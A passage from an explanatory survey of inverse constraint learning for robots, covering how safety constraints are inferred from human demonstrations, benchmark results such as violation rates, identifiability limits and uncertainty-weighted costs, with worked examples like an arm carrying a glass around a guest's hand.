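The demonstrations and their rewards are fixed, so the choice of $C$ affects only $Z(C)$. The best constraint makes $Z(C)$ as small as possible without ruling out any demonstration, so it forbids the trajectories that the person was most likely to take but didn't.

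Taken literally, this would forbid everything that nobody demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one forbidden state, action or feature at a time, always choosing the one that removes the most probability, and stop when the next addition would improve the fit too little. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a penalty on the size of the forbidden set in the objective, which serves the same purpose.

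At the table, 22 routes take at most eight steps and visit no cell twice. If these are the only possible routes and $\beta=1$, the straight one has a probability of 26% and each of the others 3.5%. Cell c is the only one that lies on some of these routes but on neither demonstration. Forbidding it rules out routes that together have 68% of the probability, and raises the probability of each demonstration from 3.5% to 11%.

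With the first demonstration alone, the algorithm gets the location wrong. Forbidding c would still remove 68% of the routes, but forbidding a removes 82%, and so, by symmetry, does forbidding e. The algorithm forbids a, then e, and stops because only the demonstrated route is left. A robot trained on this cost copies the person perfectly on this task, but the cost doesn't penalize passing over the hand. If the robot later has to move a glass from b to d, it will go straight over the hand at c.

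Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers first learned the reward from people crossing the empty room, then divided the floor into cells of one square foot and inferred which ones the volunteers were avoiding. The method detected the obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the obstacle's cells and marked three free ones. A lower stopping threshold would have found more of the obstacle but could also have marked more free cells.

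Every demonstration has to respect the constraint. If one person in a hundred carries a glass over the hand, the algorithm can no longer forbid c.

### A neural network in place of the list

A list of cells is no use for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose state consists of 113 numbers. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list with a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$, which returns a value near 1 for allowed steps and near 0 for forbidden ones. The value of a trajectory, $\zeta(\tau)$, is the product over its steps. To raise the likelihood of the demonstrations, training changes the network in the direction

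$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla\log\zeta(\tau_i)-\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla\log\zeta(\hat\tau_j),$$

where the $\tau_i$ are demonstrations and the $\hat\tau_j$ are the robot's own trajectories under the current constraint. The first term raises $\zeta$ wherever the demonstrator went, and the second lowers it wherever the robot goes. The full loop has four steps:

1. Train a policy for reward, with $1-\zeta(\tau)$ as the cost and a very small budget.
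2. Record the trajectories of this policy.
3. Update $\zeta$ with the formula above, plus a term that discourages forbidding more than necessary.
4. Return to step 1 with the new cost.

If the robot cuts across the hand, $\zeta$ falls there, and the next policy has to go around the hand. Once the robot moves like the demonstrator, the two terms cancel and the cost stops changing. Training a policy takes a long time, so Anwar and colleagues update the network several times per policy. After each update, they reweight the old trajectories to match the new network, and they stop when it differs too much from the network used to train the policy.

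The product over a long trajectory can be small even if every step looks safe, which is why RLSF abandoned it. The network also never returns exactly 1, so a budget of zero would rule out all behaviour.

In the experiments, Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah could earn reward most easily by running backwards, but the demonstrator never went more than 3 units behind the starting line. With the inferred cost, both robots matched the demonstrator's reward and safety. An ordinary classifier trained to tell demonstrations from other trajectories did much worse. Adversarial imitation learning, in which a policy trains against a classifier that is trained to distinguish it from the demonstrator, did as well as the inferred cost on these tasks.

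### A game across several tasks

The mistake about cells a and e came from seeing only one way of doing one task. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses demonstrations of several tasks that share a constraint. (This is a different team from the Kim and colleagues who trained legged robots with eleven limits.) The paper describes the problem as a game between a policy player, which earns reward under the current constraint, and a constraint player, which looks for the constraint that best distinguishes the policy player's behavior from the demonstrator's.

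Let $J_c(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ under constraint $c$. For $K$ tasks, with demonstrators $\pi_E^1,\dots,\pi_E^K$, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with any constraint from a chosen class, such as functions of the robot's position.
2. For each task $k$, train a policy $\pi^k$ to earn that task's reward while keeping its cost under $c$ within a budget of zero.
3. Pick the constraint that maximises

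$$\sum_{\text{rounds so far}}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J_c(\pi^k)-J_c(\pi_E^k)\big]-R(c).$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the constraint that does best on validation data.

The term $R(c)$ keeps the constraint from changing sharply between rounds. The sum includes policies from earlier rounds, so a new constraint has to account for the robot's old and new shortcuts. The search covers only constraints under which the demonstrators' cost is at most zero. With a single task, the budget is instead the demonstrator's cost under $c$, so the robot doesn't have to be safer than the person it learns from.

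For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that with enough rounds, one of the constraints leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and is as safe to within any chosen margin. The proof assumes that the true constraint belongs to the chosen class.

More tasks help because the demonstrator visits more cells. If another task is to fetch plates from cells a, b, d and e, the demonstrator enters those cells too. Forbidding them would then raise $J_c(\pi_E^k)$, so only forbidding cell c still separates the robot from the demonstrator. The tasks also need to make unsafe cells useful for the robot to enter, since a cell that no policy enters adds nothing to the first term.

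Kim and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze where Ant could walk through the walls but incurred a cost for doing so. With demonstrations for only one of ten goals, the network learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten separate constraints and averaging them didn't work either. Training one constraint on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the walls.

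They also tested Ant on single tasks with simpler constraints. For a straight boundary, the learned line matched the true one after ten rounds, and the robot earned more reward than the demonstrator at lower cost. A version of Chou and colleagues' method misplaced the line, and its robot's total cost was 1,958 higher than the demonstrator's. Kim and colleagues had replaced that method's trajectory sampling with a search over policies, because sampling trajectories of 1,000 or more steps isn't feasible. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the original method performs on smaller problems.

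### Demonstrators who accept some cost

The methods so far mostly infer hard constraints, which no demonstration may break. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) infers soft constraints, which only have to hold on average, like the budget of a constrained Markov decision process. This suits noisy settings, where even a careful demonstrator can't avoid every violation.

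Their method keeps a growing collection $\Pi$ of policies and alternates between two problems:

$$\pi\leftarrow\arg\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\ \text{ subject to }\ J_c(\pi)\le d,$$

$$c\leftarrow\arg\max_c\ \min_{\pi'\in\Pi}J_c(\pi')\ \text{ subject to }\ J_c(\pi_E)\le d.$$

The first step finds the best policy within the budget $d$ and adds it to the collection. The second step raises the cost of the lowest-cost policy in the collection while keeping the demonstrator within the budget. Each policy that outperforms the demonstrator by doing something the demonstrator avoids eventually exceeds the budget.

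If the person at the table carries a glass over the hand once in 20 trips, a hard constraint has to treat c as safe. A soft constraint with a budget of 0.1 can give c a cost of 1, because the person's average cost per trip is then 0.05, which is within the budget. But the robot may then cross the hand once in 10 trips, twice as often as the person did. If the learned cost can't exceed 1 per step, the designers have to account for this when they choose the budget.

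The second problem is hard to solve exactly, so Gaurav and colleagues replace the minimum with a weighted average over the collection, giving less weight to behaviour that resembles the demonstrator's. With this change, the proof that the method converges no longer holds. In two grids and two tasks of balancing a pole on a cart, the mean squared error of the learned constraint was 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for Anwar and colleagues' method, which may have needed more tuning, and 0.12 to 0.31 for adversarial imitation. A more accurate constraint didn't always bring behaviour closer to the demonstrator's. In one grid, the error was 0.04 for Gaurav and colleagues' method and 0.25 for adversarial imitation, but the two policies differed from the demonstrator by about the same amount.

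### A benchmark with known constraints

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compares methods on common tasks. In five tasks, simulated robots must stay on one side of a line, although crossing it would earn more reward. Two others use recordings of traffic on German motorways, with a speed limit of 40 metres per second in one and a minimum distance of 20 metres in the other. The demonstrations came from policies trained with the true constraint, and the researchers discarded any run that broke it.

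The benchmark measures the violation rate, which is the share of runs in which the trained robot breaks the true constraint, and the feasible reward, which is the reward the robot earns before its first violation. The table gives the violation rates for adversarial learning, a simple classifier, the maximum-entropy method of Anwar and colleagues, and the benchmark team's own method, VICRL, which learns a probability distribution over constraints.

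| Task | Adversarial | Classifier | Maximum entropy | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Motorway, speed | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Motorway, distance | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

VICRL had the highest feasible reward on four of the seven tasks. On the motorway, the adversarial method looks safest by the two constraints, but neither covers leaving the road, which its car did much more often than the others. None of the methods reliably kept Pendulum or Swimmer within the limit, even though every demonstration respected it.

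Two further tests used noisier conditions. In the first, some demonstrations contained violations. As their share rose from 20% to 50% and 80%, the robots broke the constraint more often and their feasible reward fell. The adversarial method and the classifier were affected most. The maximum-entropy method was the most robust, but it too did much worse at 80%.

In the second, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the robots' movements. The methods kept working until the noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.1. A moderate amount even reduced violations for the classifier and the maximum-entropy method, because it led them to infer stricter constraints. Gaurav and colleagues likewise found that a little noise in the demonstrations improved the learned constraint, while a lot made it worse.

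The benchmark also includes 7-by-7 grids in which the inferred constraint is easy to see. In most of these grids, the methods forbade more cells than the true constraint did, despite including terms meant to prevent this. Most policies still matched the demonstrator closely, so good behaviour on the demonstrated task was weak evidence that the inferred cost was correct.

### Learning safe behaviour without a separate constraint

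If a trajectory's safety is calculated as a product over its steps, one unfamiliar step makes the whole trajectory look unsafe, and the robot then gains nothing by returning to safety. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) addresses this with SafeQIL, a method that judges each step separately and doesn't produce an explicit constraint.

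A classifier $\phi(s)$ estimates the probability that a state comes from the demonstrations. The robot's reward at each step is in effect

$$\phi(s)\,r(s,a)+\big(1-\phi(s)\big)\log\phi(s).$$

In a familiar state, this is close to the task reward. If $r$ is 1, it falls to 0.15 when $\phi$ is 0.5 and to about −2 when $\phi$ is 0.1. A robot that strays can therefore earn normal rewards again by returning to familiar states. SafeQIL also discourages the robot from predicting more future reward in an unfamiliar state than in a similar demonstrated one, so that optimistic predictions don't lead it into unfamiliar states.

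Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with people steering by keyboard and incurring no cost at all. They trained each method three times. The table gives average reward, then average cost:

| Task | Reward only | VICRL | Adversarial imitation | SafeQIL | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 27.5 / 49.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 7.2 / 44.8 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
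| Point Circle | 58.8 / 392.2 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 11.9 / 34.0 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Car Button | 19.5 / 299.3 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 0.1 / 98.2 | −3.8 / 70.1 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Car Push | 1.5 / 245.4 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 0.8 / 88.0 | −0.6 / 57.2 | 7.5 / 0 |

In every task, SafeQIL had a lower cost than training on reward alone, by 30% to 93%, and a lower cost than Anwar and colleagues' method in either configuration tested. But people did better than SafeQIL on both reward and cost in three of the four tasks, and SafeQIL's average reward in the two car tasks was negative. Papadopoulos and Vouros present the car results as a better compromise than VICRL's. SafeQIL did get a higher reward than VICRL in those tasks, but neither method's robot was performing them.

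VICRL did very well in Point Circle, where the robot only has to stay between boundaries. In Point Goal, where it has to navigate around scattered hazards, its cost was close to the 57.2 that its underlying algorithm incurred without any constraint, so the inferred constraint apparently had little effect. Removing SafeQIL's cap on expected reward lowered its average cost in Point Goal from 34.2 to 29.0, but raised the standard deviation between training runs from 2.7 to 14.0. The cap seems to make the results more consistent but not safer on average, though this is based on only three runs.

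### From an inferred constraint to a safety filter

Designers can also use an inferred constraint to correct a robot that is already working. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use it to train a control barrier function $B(x)$, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Like the gentler of the filters for the bag of sweets, the new filter picks the allowed command closest to the ordinary controller's choice. A command is allowed if

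$$\dot B+\alpha(B)\ge 0,$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes under that command and $\alpha$ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. For an arm that can change speed instantly, $B$ could be the gap to a hand in metres. With $\alpha(B)=2B$, the arm may approach at no more than 1 metre per second from 50 centimetres away and 0.2 metres per second from 10 centimetres.

Training such a function usually requires states labelled safe or unsafe. Yang and Sibai get the labels from a version of Kim and colleagues' game:

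1. Run the ordinary controller in simulation and label the states it visits with the current constraint.
2. Train the barrier function on these labels.
3. Run the controller again with the barrier function as a filter.
4. Update the constraint to separate the states visited in step 3 from those in the demonstrations, then return to step 1.

Skipping the barrier function until the last round can save time. In the earlier rounds, a search over a grid of possible commands rules out those that lead into a forbidden state and picks the one closest to the controller's choice from the rest. This works only for robots with few motors, because the grid grows quickly with each additional motor.

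They tested the method on a point robot, a simple car, an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor. It outperformed two methods that learn a barrier from demonstrations without using the ordinary controller. One labels the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe, and the other labels as unsafe the states that follow from actions the demonstrator was unlikely to take. The new barrier also performed about as well as one trained on the true labels. The demonstrations came from the same controller with a known barrier function added to it, so the demonstrator departed from the controller only for safety. A person might also depart from it out of habit or preference, and the method would then learn to forbid safe states that the person avoided.

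## What demonstrations cannot reveal about a constraint

A person who carries a glass around a guest's hand shows that something is wrong with the shorter route. If a hot pan stands at the back of the table, where the person has no reason to go, the demonstration doesn't reveal it. More recordings of the same task don't help, because the person wouldn't go there with or without the pan.

### Costs that fit the same demonstrations

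*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the feasible cost set, which contains every cost that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate its conditions. They suppose that the robot takes one action and then continues as the demonstrator would, and compare the result with the demonstrator's own behaviour:

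| Action | Reward compared with the demonstrator's | Extra cost that the action must have |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator takes it | The same | None |
| The demonstrator avoids it | Higher | More than zero |
| The demonstrator avoids it | The same or lower | None |

On the table with 21 cells, the person in the second demonstration steps up from cell b instead of moving on to c, where the hand is. Moving on would have earned more reward, so any cost that fits the demonstration must be above zero at c. The value there can be 0.01 or 100, since any positive cost rules out the step when the budget is zero. With a positive budget the size would matter, but the demonstration doesn't determine it.

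If the hot pan stands in row 3, the last line of the conditions gives it no cost, because a route through row 3 earns less reward. This is a convention that the demonstrations don't support. Liu and colleagues note that methods generally look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data, to make the answer identifiable. The convention prevents many false alarms but misses every hazard that the demonstrator had no reason to approach. The smallest set may not be unique either, as the five suspect cells after the first demonstration show.

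### When a reward can stand in for a constraint

The ambiguity gets worse if the reward is unknown too. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies the reverse of constraint inference, where the observer knows the limit and must infer the reward. In its smallest example, a demonstrator repeatedly chooses between two actions, may choose the second at most 75% of the time, and gets a bonus for varying its choices. The second action earns 2 points more than the first, so the demonstrator would choose it 88% of the time without the limit and chooses it 75% of the time with the limit.

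An advantage of 1.1 points with no limit would produce the same 75%. An observer who sees only the behaviour can't tell a strong preference limited by a constraint from a weaker preference without one.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove more generally that if the demonstrator uses up a cost budget exactly, adding any positive multiple of that cost to the reward leaves the behaviour optimal. They also prove that, under some technical conditions, a learned reward carries over to all slightly different dynamics and all budgets only if it equals the true reward apart from an added constant. In a test on a 36-cell grid, they learned rewards with and without accounting for two known limits, then removed the limits. The rewards learned with the limits lost at most 0.0017 of the demonstrator's objective, while those learned without them lost 0.29 and 0.59.

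Constraint inference can become a form of reward inference. The usual methods combine reward and cost as $r-\lambda c$ and search for the cost $c$ and the multiplier $\lambda$ in separate loops. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the multiplier is unnecessary if the permitted costs form a convex cone, which implies that every positive multiple of a permitted cost is also permitted. A cost of 0.5 with a multiplier of 6 then has the same effect as a cost of 3 with a multiplier of 1, so the algorithm can learn the product directly as a correction to the known reward. Costs restricted to 0 or 1 don't form a convex cone.

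On the five simulated-robot tasks from Liu and colleagues' benchmark, the simpler method earned more reward before the first violation than the maximum-entropy method, and it had fewer violations on most measures. The two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so Hugessen and colleagues don't conclude that the simpler one is always better.

Yue and colleagues agree that a reward correction is easier to learn. Their upper bound on the number of samples it needs is smaller than the bound for a separate cost by a factor of about $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 10,000 when the discount $\gamma$ is 0.99. They object to how the correction transfers to new tasks. Suppose the algorithm has learned a correction of −3 for cell c. The straight route takes six steps and the detour eight, with a penalty of one point per step, so they score −9 and −8 and the arm goes around the hand. If a later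 task is more urgent and the penalty rises to two points per step, the scores become −15 and −16, and the arm crosses the hand. A separate cost with a budget of zero would still forbid the crossing.

Hugessen and colleagues propose avoiding this by using the learned correction as a cost in the new task, with a new multiplier. The danger therefore comes from keeping the correction as a fixed penalty, and any fixed penalty has this weakness.

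### Why exact inference finds the reachable tube

Qadri and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, constraint inference recovers the backward reachable tube, where failure is already inevitable, and not the failure set. Let $\rho_E(s)$ be how often the demonstrator visits state $s$, and $\rho_0(s)$ how often a robot trained without any constraint visits it. The proof has four steps:

1. **The demonstrator never enters the tube.** Entering it would lead to failure, and the demonstrator never fails. So $\rho_E(s)=0$ everywhere in the tube.
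2. **Every other state gets some visits.** Both the demonstrator and the robot receive a bonus for random behaviour, which gives every permitted trajectory some probability. The robot has no constraint yet, so $\rho_0(s)>0$ everywhere. The demonstrator visits every state outside the tube.
3. **The algorithm trains a classifier to tell the two apart.** The best possible classifier is
$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_0(s)}{\rho_E(s)} .$$
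4. **Its value is infinite exactly in the tube.** There the denominator is zero. Elsewhere both numbers are positive, so the value is finite.

A single round of inference is therefore enough. The theorem requires exact training, a classifier that can represent any function of the state, and a demonstrator who is optimal and has a budget of zero. The strongest assumption is that the demonstrator visits every safe state. Without it, $\rho_E$ is also zero in safe states that the demonstrator did not visit, so the classifier forbids them along with the tube. This is the opposite of the smallest-set convention. The classifier would correctly forbid the hot pan in row 3, but it would also forbid the rest of the row.

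Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car with a round obstacle. One version could change speed and direction quickly, and the other had less than half as much control. They trained demonstrators on about 200 pairs of starting points and goals, then ran five rounds of Kim and colleagues' multi-task game. For comparison, they computed each version's true tube numerically.

The learned sets resembled the tubes, and the less agile car had the larger tube. The agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that researchers may have overlooked the difference between tube and obstacle because they mostly test agile robots. The evidence that the learned sets match the tubes is mainly visual, since the accuracy scores are labelled as comparisons with the obstacle, not the tube. Qadri and colleagues attribute the classification errors to gaps in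 the demonstrations.

### Two cars with different brakes

A car driving at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and 20 metres if it brakes at 2.5. Suppose two cars, one with each braking rate, drive straight at a wall and can't swerve. A constraint learned from the car with stronger brakes forbids driving at 10 metres per second within 10 metres of the wall, while one learned from the car with weaker brakes forbids it within 20 metres.

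The effect of swapping the cars' constraints depends on how the designers use those constraints. A safety filter might let a car drive normally until it is about to enter a forbidden state, then brake fully. Or the designers can retrain the car with the learned constraint as the cost and a budget of zero.

| Constraint from | Used on | As a filter | After ideal retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong brakes | Weak brakes | Brakes at 10 m and hits the wall at 7.1 m/s | Brakes at 20 m, as it should |
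| Weak brakes | Strong brakes | Brakes at 20 m, though 10 m would do | Brakes at 20 m, though 10 m would do |

Retraining helps the car with weak brakes because the constraint also covers lower speeds. If the car starts braking 15 metres from the wall, it is still moving at 7.1 metres per second when it is 5 metres away. Even strong brakes would need all 5 metres to stop it, so going any further incurs a cost. The car can avoid that cost only by starting to brake 20 metres from the wall. With a positive budget, however, the constraint might permit some crashes, because the cost starts later than it would with the car's own tube.

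Retraining doesn't help when a car with strong brakes is given a constraint learned from a car with weak ones. The car still has to avoid states from which it could easily stop, and it might be unable to drive down a narrow street.

Qadri and colleagues also expect too much caution when a constraint moves from a moderately agile robot to a less agile one. Their argument shows that the less agile robot avoids all of its own tube, but not that it avoids anything more. In the example with the brakes, it avoids exactly its own tube, and the same holds whenever it can do nothing that the other robot can't.

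They suggest getting closer to the failure set by collecting demonstrations from robots with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. For the two cars, that gives the 10-metre tube. Adding demonstrations from a car that could stop almost instantly would shrink the tube nearly to the wall. Another option is to learn the constraint from features that don't depend on the robot's dynamics. The cost that transferred from Point to Doggo used such features.

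### Wrong rewards, habits and violations

All these results assume that the designers know what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. If the designers are wrong, the algorithm can mistake a habit or a preference for a hazard, and the robot learns to treat safe behavior as dangerous.

A wrong reward can also hide a hazard. If the designers assume that the person prefers row 2 for its own sake, that preference explains the detour around the hand without a constraint. The algorithm then gives the hand no cost, and a robot later rewarded for speed goes straight over it.

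Clumsiness has much the same effect as an unknown preference. Suppose the person carries the glass through row 3, which takes ten steps, although the route through row 2 is safe and takes eight. Under Chou and colleagues' method, at least one of the five middle cells of row 2 must then be forbidden. The method allows for suboptimal demonstrations, but the 10% tolerance used in the driving experiment would not prevent this error, because the safe route is 20% shorter.

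An experiment with simulated robots shows a similar error. In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) inferred the position of a wall from one demonstration per robot. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues behind SafeVLA.) The true wall was at −3.0 for both robots. The method placed it at −2.98 for HalfCheetah but at −2.05 for Ant, whose demonstration was further from optimal. Because the method requires the demonstration to respect the inferred wall, Ant presumably never went further back than −2.05. The inferred constraint forbids the unused strip between −2.05 and the true wall.

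A competing method, ICSDICE, placed Ant's wall at −3.99, which missed almost one unit of hazard, and HalfCheetah's at −1.23, which forbade nearly two units of safe ground. ICSDICE also learns from recordings that may contain violations.

If the demonstrations contain violations, the robot may learn that those violations are allowed. Under a hard constraint, a single demonstration of carrying a glass over the hand is enough to cause this. A classifier can tolerate some violations. If an unconstrained robot spends half its time in a forbidden area and the demonstrators spend 1% of theirs there, the formula from the proof gives $\log 50$, or about 3.9. This is lower than the infinite value it would give if the demonstrators never entered the area, but it may still be above the threshold for a cost.

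The evidence on how much violations in the demonstrations matter is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that robots broke the constraint more often as the share of demonstrations with violations rose. Hugessen and colleagues used HalfCheetah data from the same benchmark, with violations in 20%, 50% and 80% of the demonstrations. Both their method and the maximum-entropy method kept the violation rate near zero at all three levels, though rewards varied widely between training runs. A demonstration was included in these percentages if it had at least one violation, so the demonstrators may still have spent little time behind the wall. That could explain why the inferred cost still prevented violations, but the experiment didn't test this explanation and covered only one robot.

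### More tasks and mixtures of demonstrated behaviour

Demonstrations of several tasks reduce the ambiguity. In Kim and colleagues' maze, demonstrations of ten tasks together approximately revealed the walls. Qadri and colleagues add that varied tasks make their theorem more realistic, because the demonstrators must visit every safe state between them, but no single demonstrator has to visit them all.

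This assumes that every task has the same constraint and that the designers know each task's reward. Training a policy for every task in every round also takes a lot of computation. Qadri and colleagues stopped at about 200 tasks for this reason, and still had gaps in a world with one obstacle. The hot pan also stays hidden until somebody demonstrates a task in which going through its cell would be worthwhile.

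Another approach keeps the robot within mixtures of what people have demonstrated, instead of trying to locate the hazard. Qadri and colleagues describe one such method, by Lindner and colleagues (2024), which uses safe demonstrations from different tasks. It summarises each demonstration by its feature expectations, such as the average number of visits to each cell. For a new task, the robot may follow only policies whose feature expectations are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones.

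The method doesn't need to know the demonstrators' rewards. Suppose the true cost is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights, and every demonstrator $\pi_i$ stayed within the budget $d$. If the mixture gives demonstrator $i$ the weight $\alpha_i$, and the weights add up to 1, its cost is

$$J_c(\pi)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,J_c(\pi_i)\le d .$$

The mixture is therefore within the budget whatever the true weights are, so the designers don't have to decide which of the many costs that fit the demonstrations is correct.

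The guarantee depends on the choice of features. Suppose one demonstrator moves the arm to the left of a person's hand and another moves it to the right. If the features count visits to each cell, their average describes an arm that goes left half the time and right half the time, which is safe. If the only feature is the arm's average position, the average also describes an arm that goes straight over the hand. The guarantee fails in the second case because the danger of hitting the hand is not a weighted sum of positions.

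The restriction can also rule out a lot of safe behavior. If no demonstration includes a visit to row 3, every mixture has zero visits there, so the robot can't fetch a plate from row 3 even if the whole row is safe. And if a demonstration contains a violation, mixtures that give it a large weight may exceed the budget.

### Learning without unsafe data

Most neural methods learn a constraint by comparing the demonstrations with trajectories that may break it. A robot has to produce those trajectories, which is dangerous outside a simulator. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues presented Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), which generates them in a learned model of the robot's motion:

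1. **Learn the motion.** Train a model on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. **Try alternatives.** Start from a demonstrated state and change the next 24 actions at random. Use the model to predict the result, and repeat this 64 times.
3. **Keep the better ones.** Add up the reward over the 24 steps and the predicted reward afterwards. Keep an alternative only if it beats the demonstrated actions.
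4. **Train the cost.** Raise the average cost along the alternatives that remain, and keep the demonstrated steps at or below zero.

If the demonstrator was optimal and the predictions are exact, any behavior that earns a higher reward must break the constraint at some point. The training also uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the best solution of a constrained problem. Where a small change in action would still raise the reward, these conditions require that a constraint blocks that change.

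In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the learned and true unsafe areas, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap averaged 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE. A planner spent 4% to 9% of its time in unsafe areas when it used CF-KKT's maps and 14% to 21% when it used ICSDICE's. Even with the true map, the planner spent up to 6% of its time there because it cut corners.

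The next experiments covered five tasks with walking and running robots, with ten training runs for each. The table gives the average number of unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. The last two columns use a learned reward instead of the known one. The first version learned only the size of the reward, and the second also learned how it changes with small changes in state and action.

| Task | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | CF-KKT, learned reward | CF-KKT, learned reward and slopes |
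|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Ant, joint-speed limit | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 | 67.0 |
| Hopper, joint-angle limit | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 | 37.3 |
| HalfCheetah, wall | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 | 51.1 |
| Walker, speed limit | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 | 100.2 |

When the reward was known, CF-KKT had 35% to 97% fewer unsafe steps than ICSDICE, although HalfCheetah still spent more than 5% of its time behind the wall. A learned reward that matched only the size of the true one increased violations on every task. Matching the slopes reversed much of that increase, but the slopes came from the true reward, so they wouldn't be available if that reward were unknown.

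Depending on the task, 92% to 100% of the alternatives that the method kept broke the true constraint at least once. But the training raises the average cost of the whole alternative, including any safe steps before the violation. For HalfCheetah, none of the alternatives was unsafe at its first step, while 83% were unsafe at their last. Raising the cost of those safe steps may be one reason the learned constraint accepted fewer of the recorded steps than the true constraint did on all five tasks.

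The method needs both halves. The cost rejected every recorded step on all five tasks when it was trained only on the alternatives, and HalfCheetah and Walker got almost no reward. When it was trained only on the KKT conditions and the demonstrations, it was too permissive on four of the five tasks.

The cost can be learned without unsafe data, but the policies for the walking and running robots learned from 200,000 recorded steps that may contain violations. The learned constraint filtered out the steps it classified as unsafe. The planner used in the mazes needed no such recordings.

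CF-KKT also depends on a near-optimal demonstrator and a motion model that stays accurate slightly beyond the demonstrations. It keeps only alternatives that earn more reward than the demonstrations, so it would give the hot pan no cost unless a higher-reward route led through it.

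## Training with a cost that is known to be uncertain

Designers can often tell where a cost model is guessing, even if they don't know the right answer. A common precaution is to charge the robot extra in those places:

$$c_\beta(s,a)=\hat c(s,a)+\beta\,\sigma(s,a).$$

Here $\sigma$ measures the uncertainty in the estimate $\hat c$, and the designer chooses $\beta$, the weight given to that uncertainty. Training then uses $c_\beta$ as the cost.

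### What a higher price buys

The robot that carries trays to the kitchen has a budget of 5. Its short route includes 20 unsafe steps, and its safe route takes 100 steps. Suppose the designers train five cost models on the same labels, with different random starting values. For each step on the short route, four models predict a cost of 0 and the fifth predicts 0.5, so the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.2. For each step on the safe route, the same four models predict 0 and the fifth predicts 0.05, so the mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.02.

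| β | Short route | Safe route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | The robot takes the short route, with 20 unsafe steps |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | The robot takes the safe route |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | The robot takes the safe route |
| 3 | 14 | 7 | Both routes exceed the budget |

Any $\beta$ above 0.75 and up to 2 gives the right result. A lower value fails to flag the hazard, and a higher one wrongly flags the only safe route. The designers can't calculate this range without the true costs, which they don't know.

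Small uncertainties also add up over a long route. If the safe route took 200 steps, it would have the same total as the short route at every $\beta$, so no choice of $\beta$ could distinguish them.

### How to measure doubt

Disagreement among several models is the usual measure, but models can disagree for a harmless reason. If a block slides unpredictably, two good models may give different predictions simply because the outcome is random. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, separate this randomness from ignorance. They train $K$ small networks to predict the world model's next latent state, each with its own error bars, and calculate

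$$u=H\Big(\tfrac1K\sum_k f_k\Big)-\tfrac1K\sum_k H(f_k),$$

where $f_k$ is the prediction of network $k$ and $H$ measures how spread out a prediction is. The formula subtracts the spread that the networks expect from the spread of their combined prediction. Suppose one network predicts that a block will move 1 centimetre and another predicts 3. If both expect random variation with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, $u$ is 0.12. If they expect only half a centimetre, $u$ is 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks.

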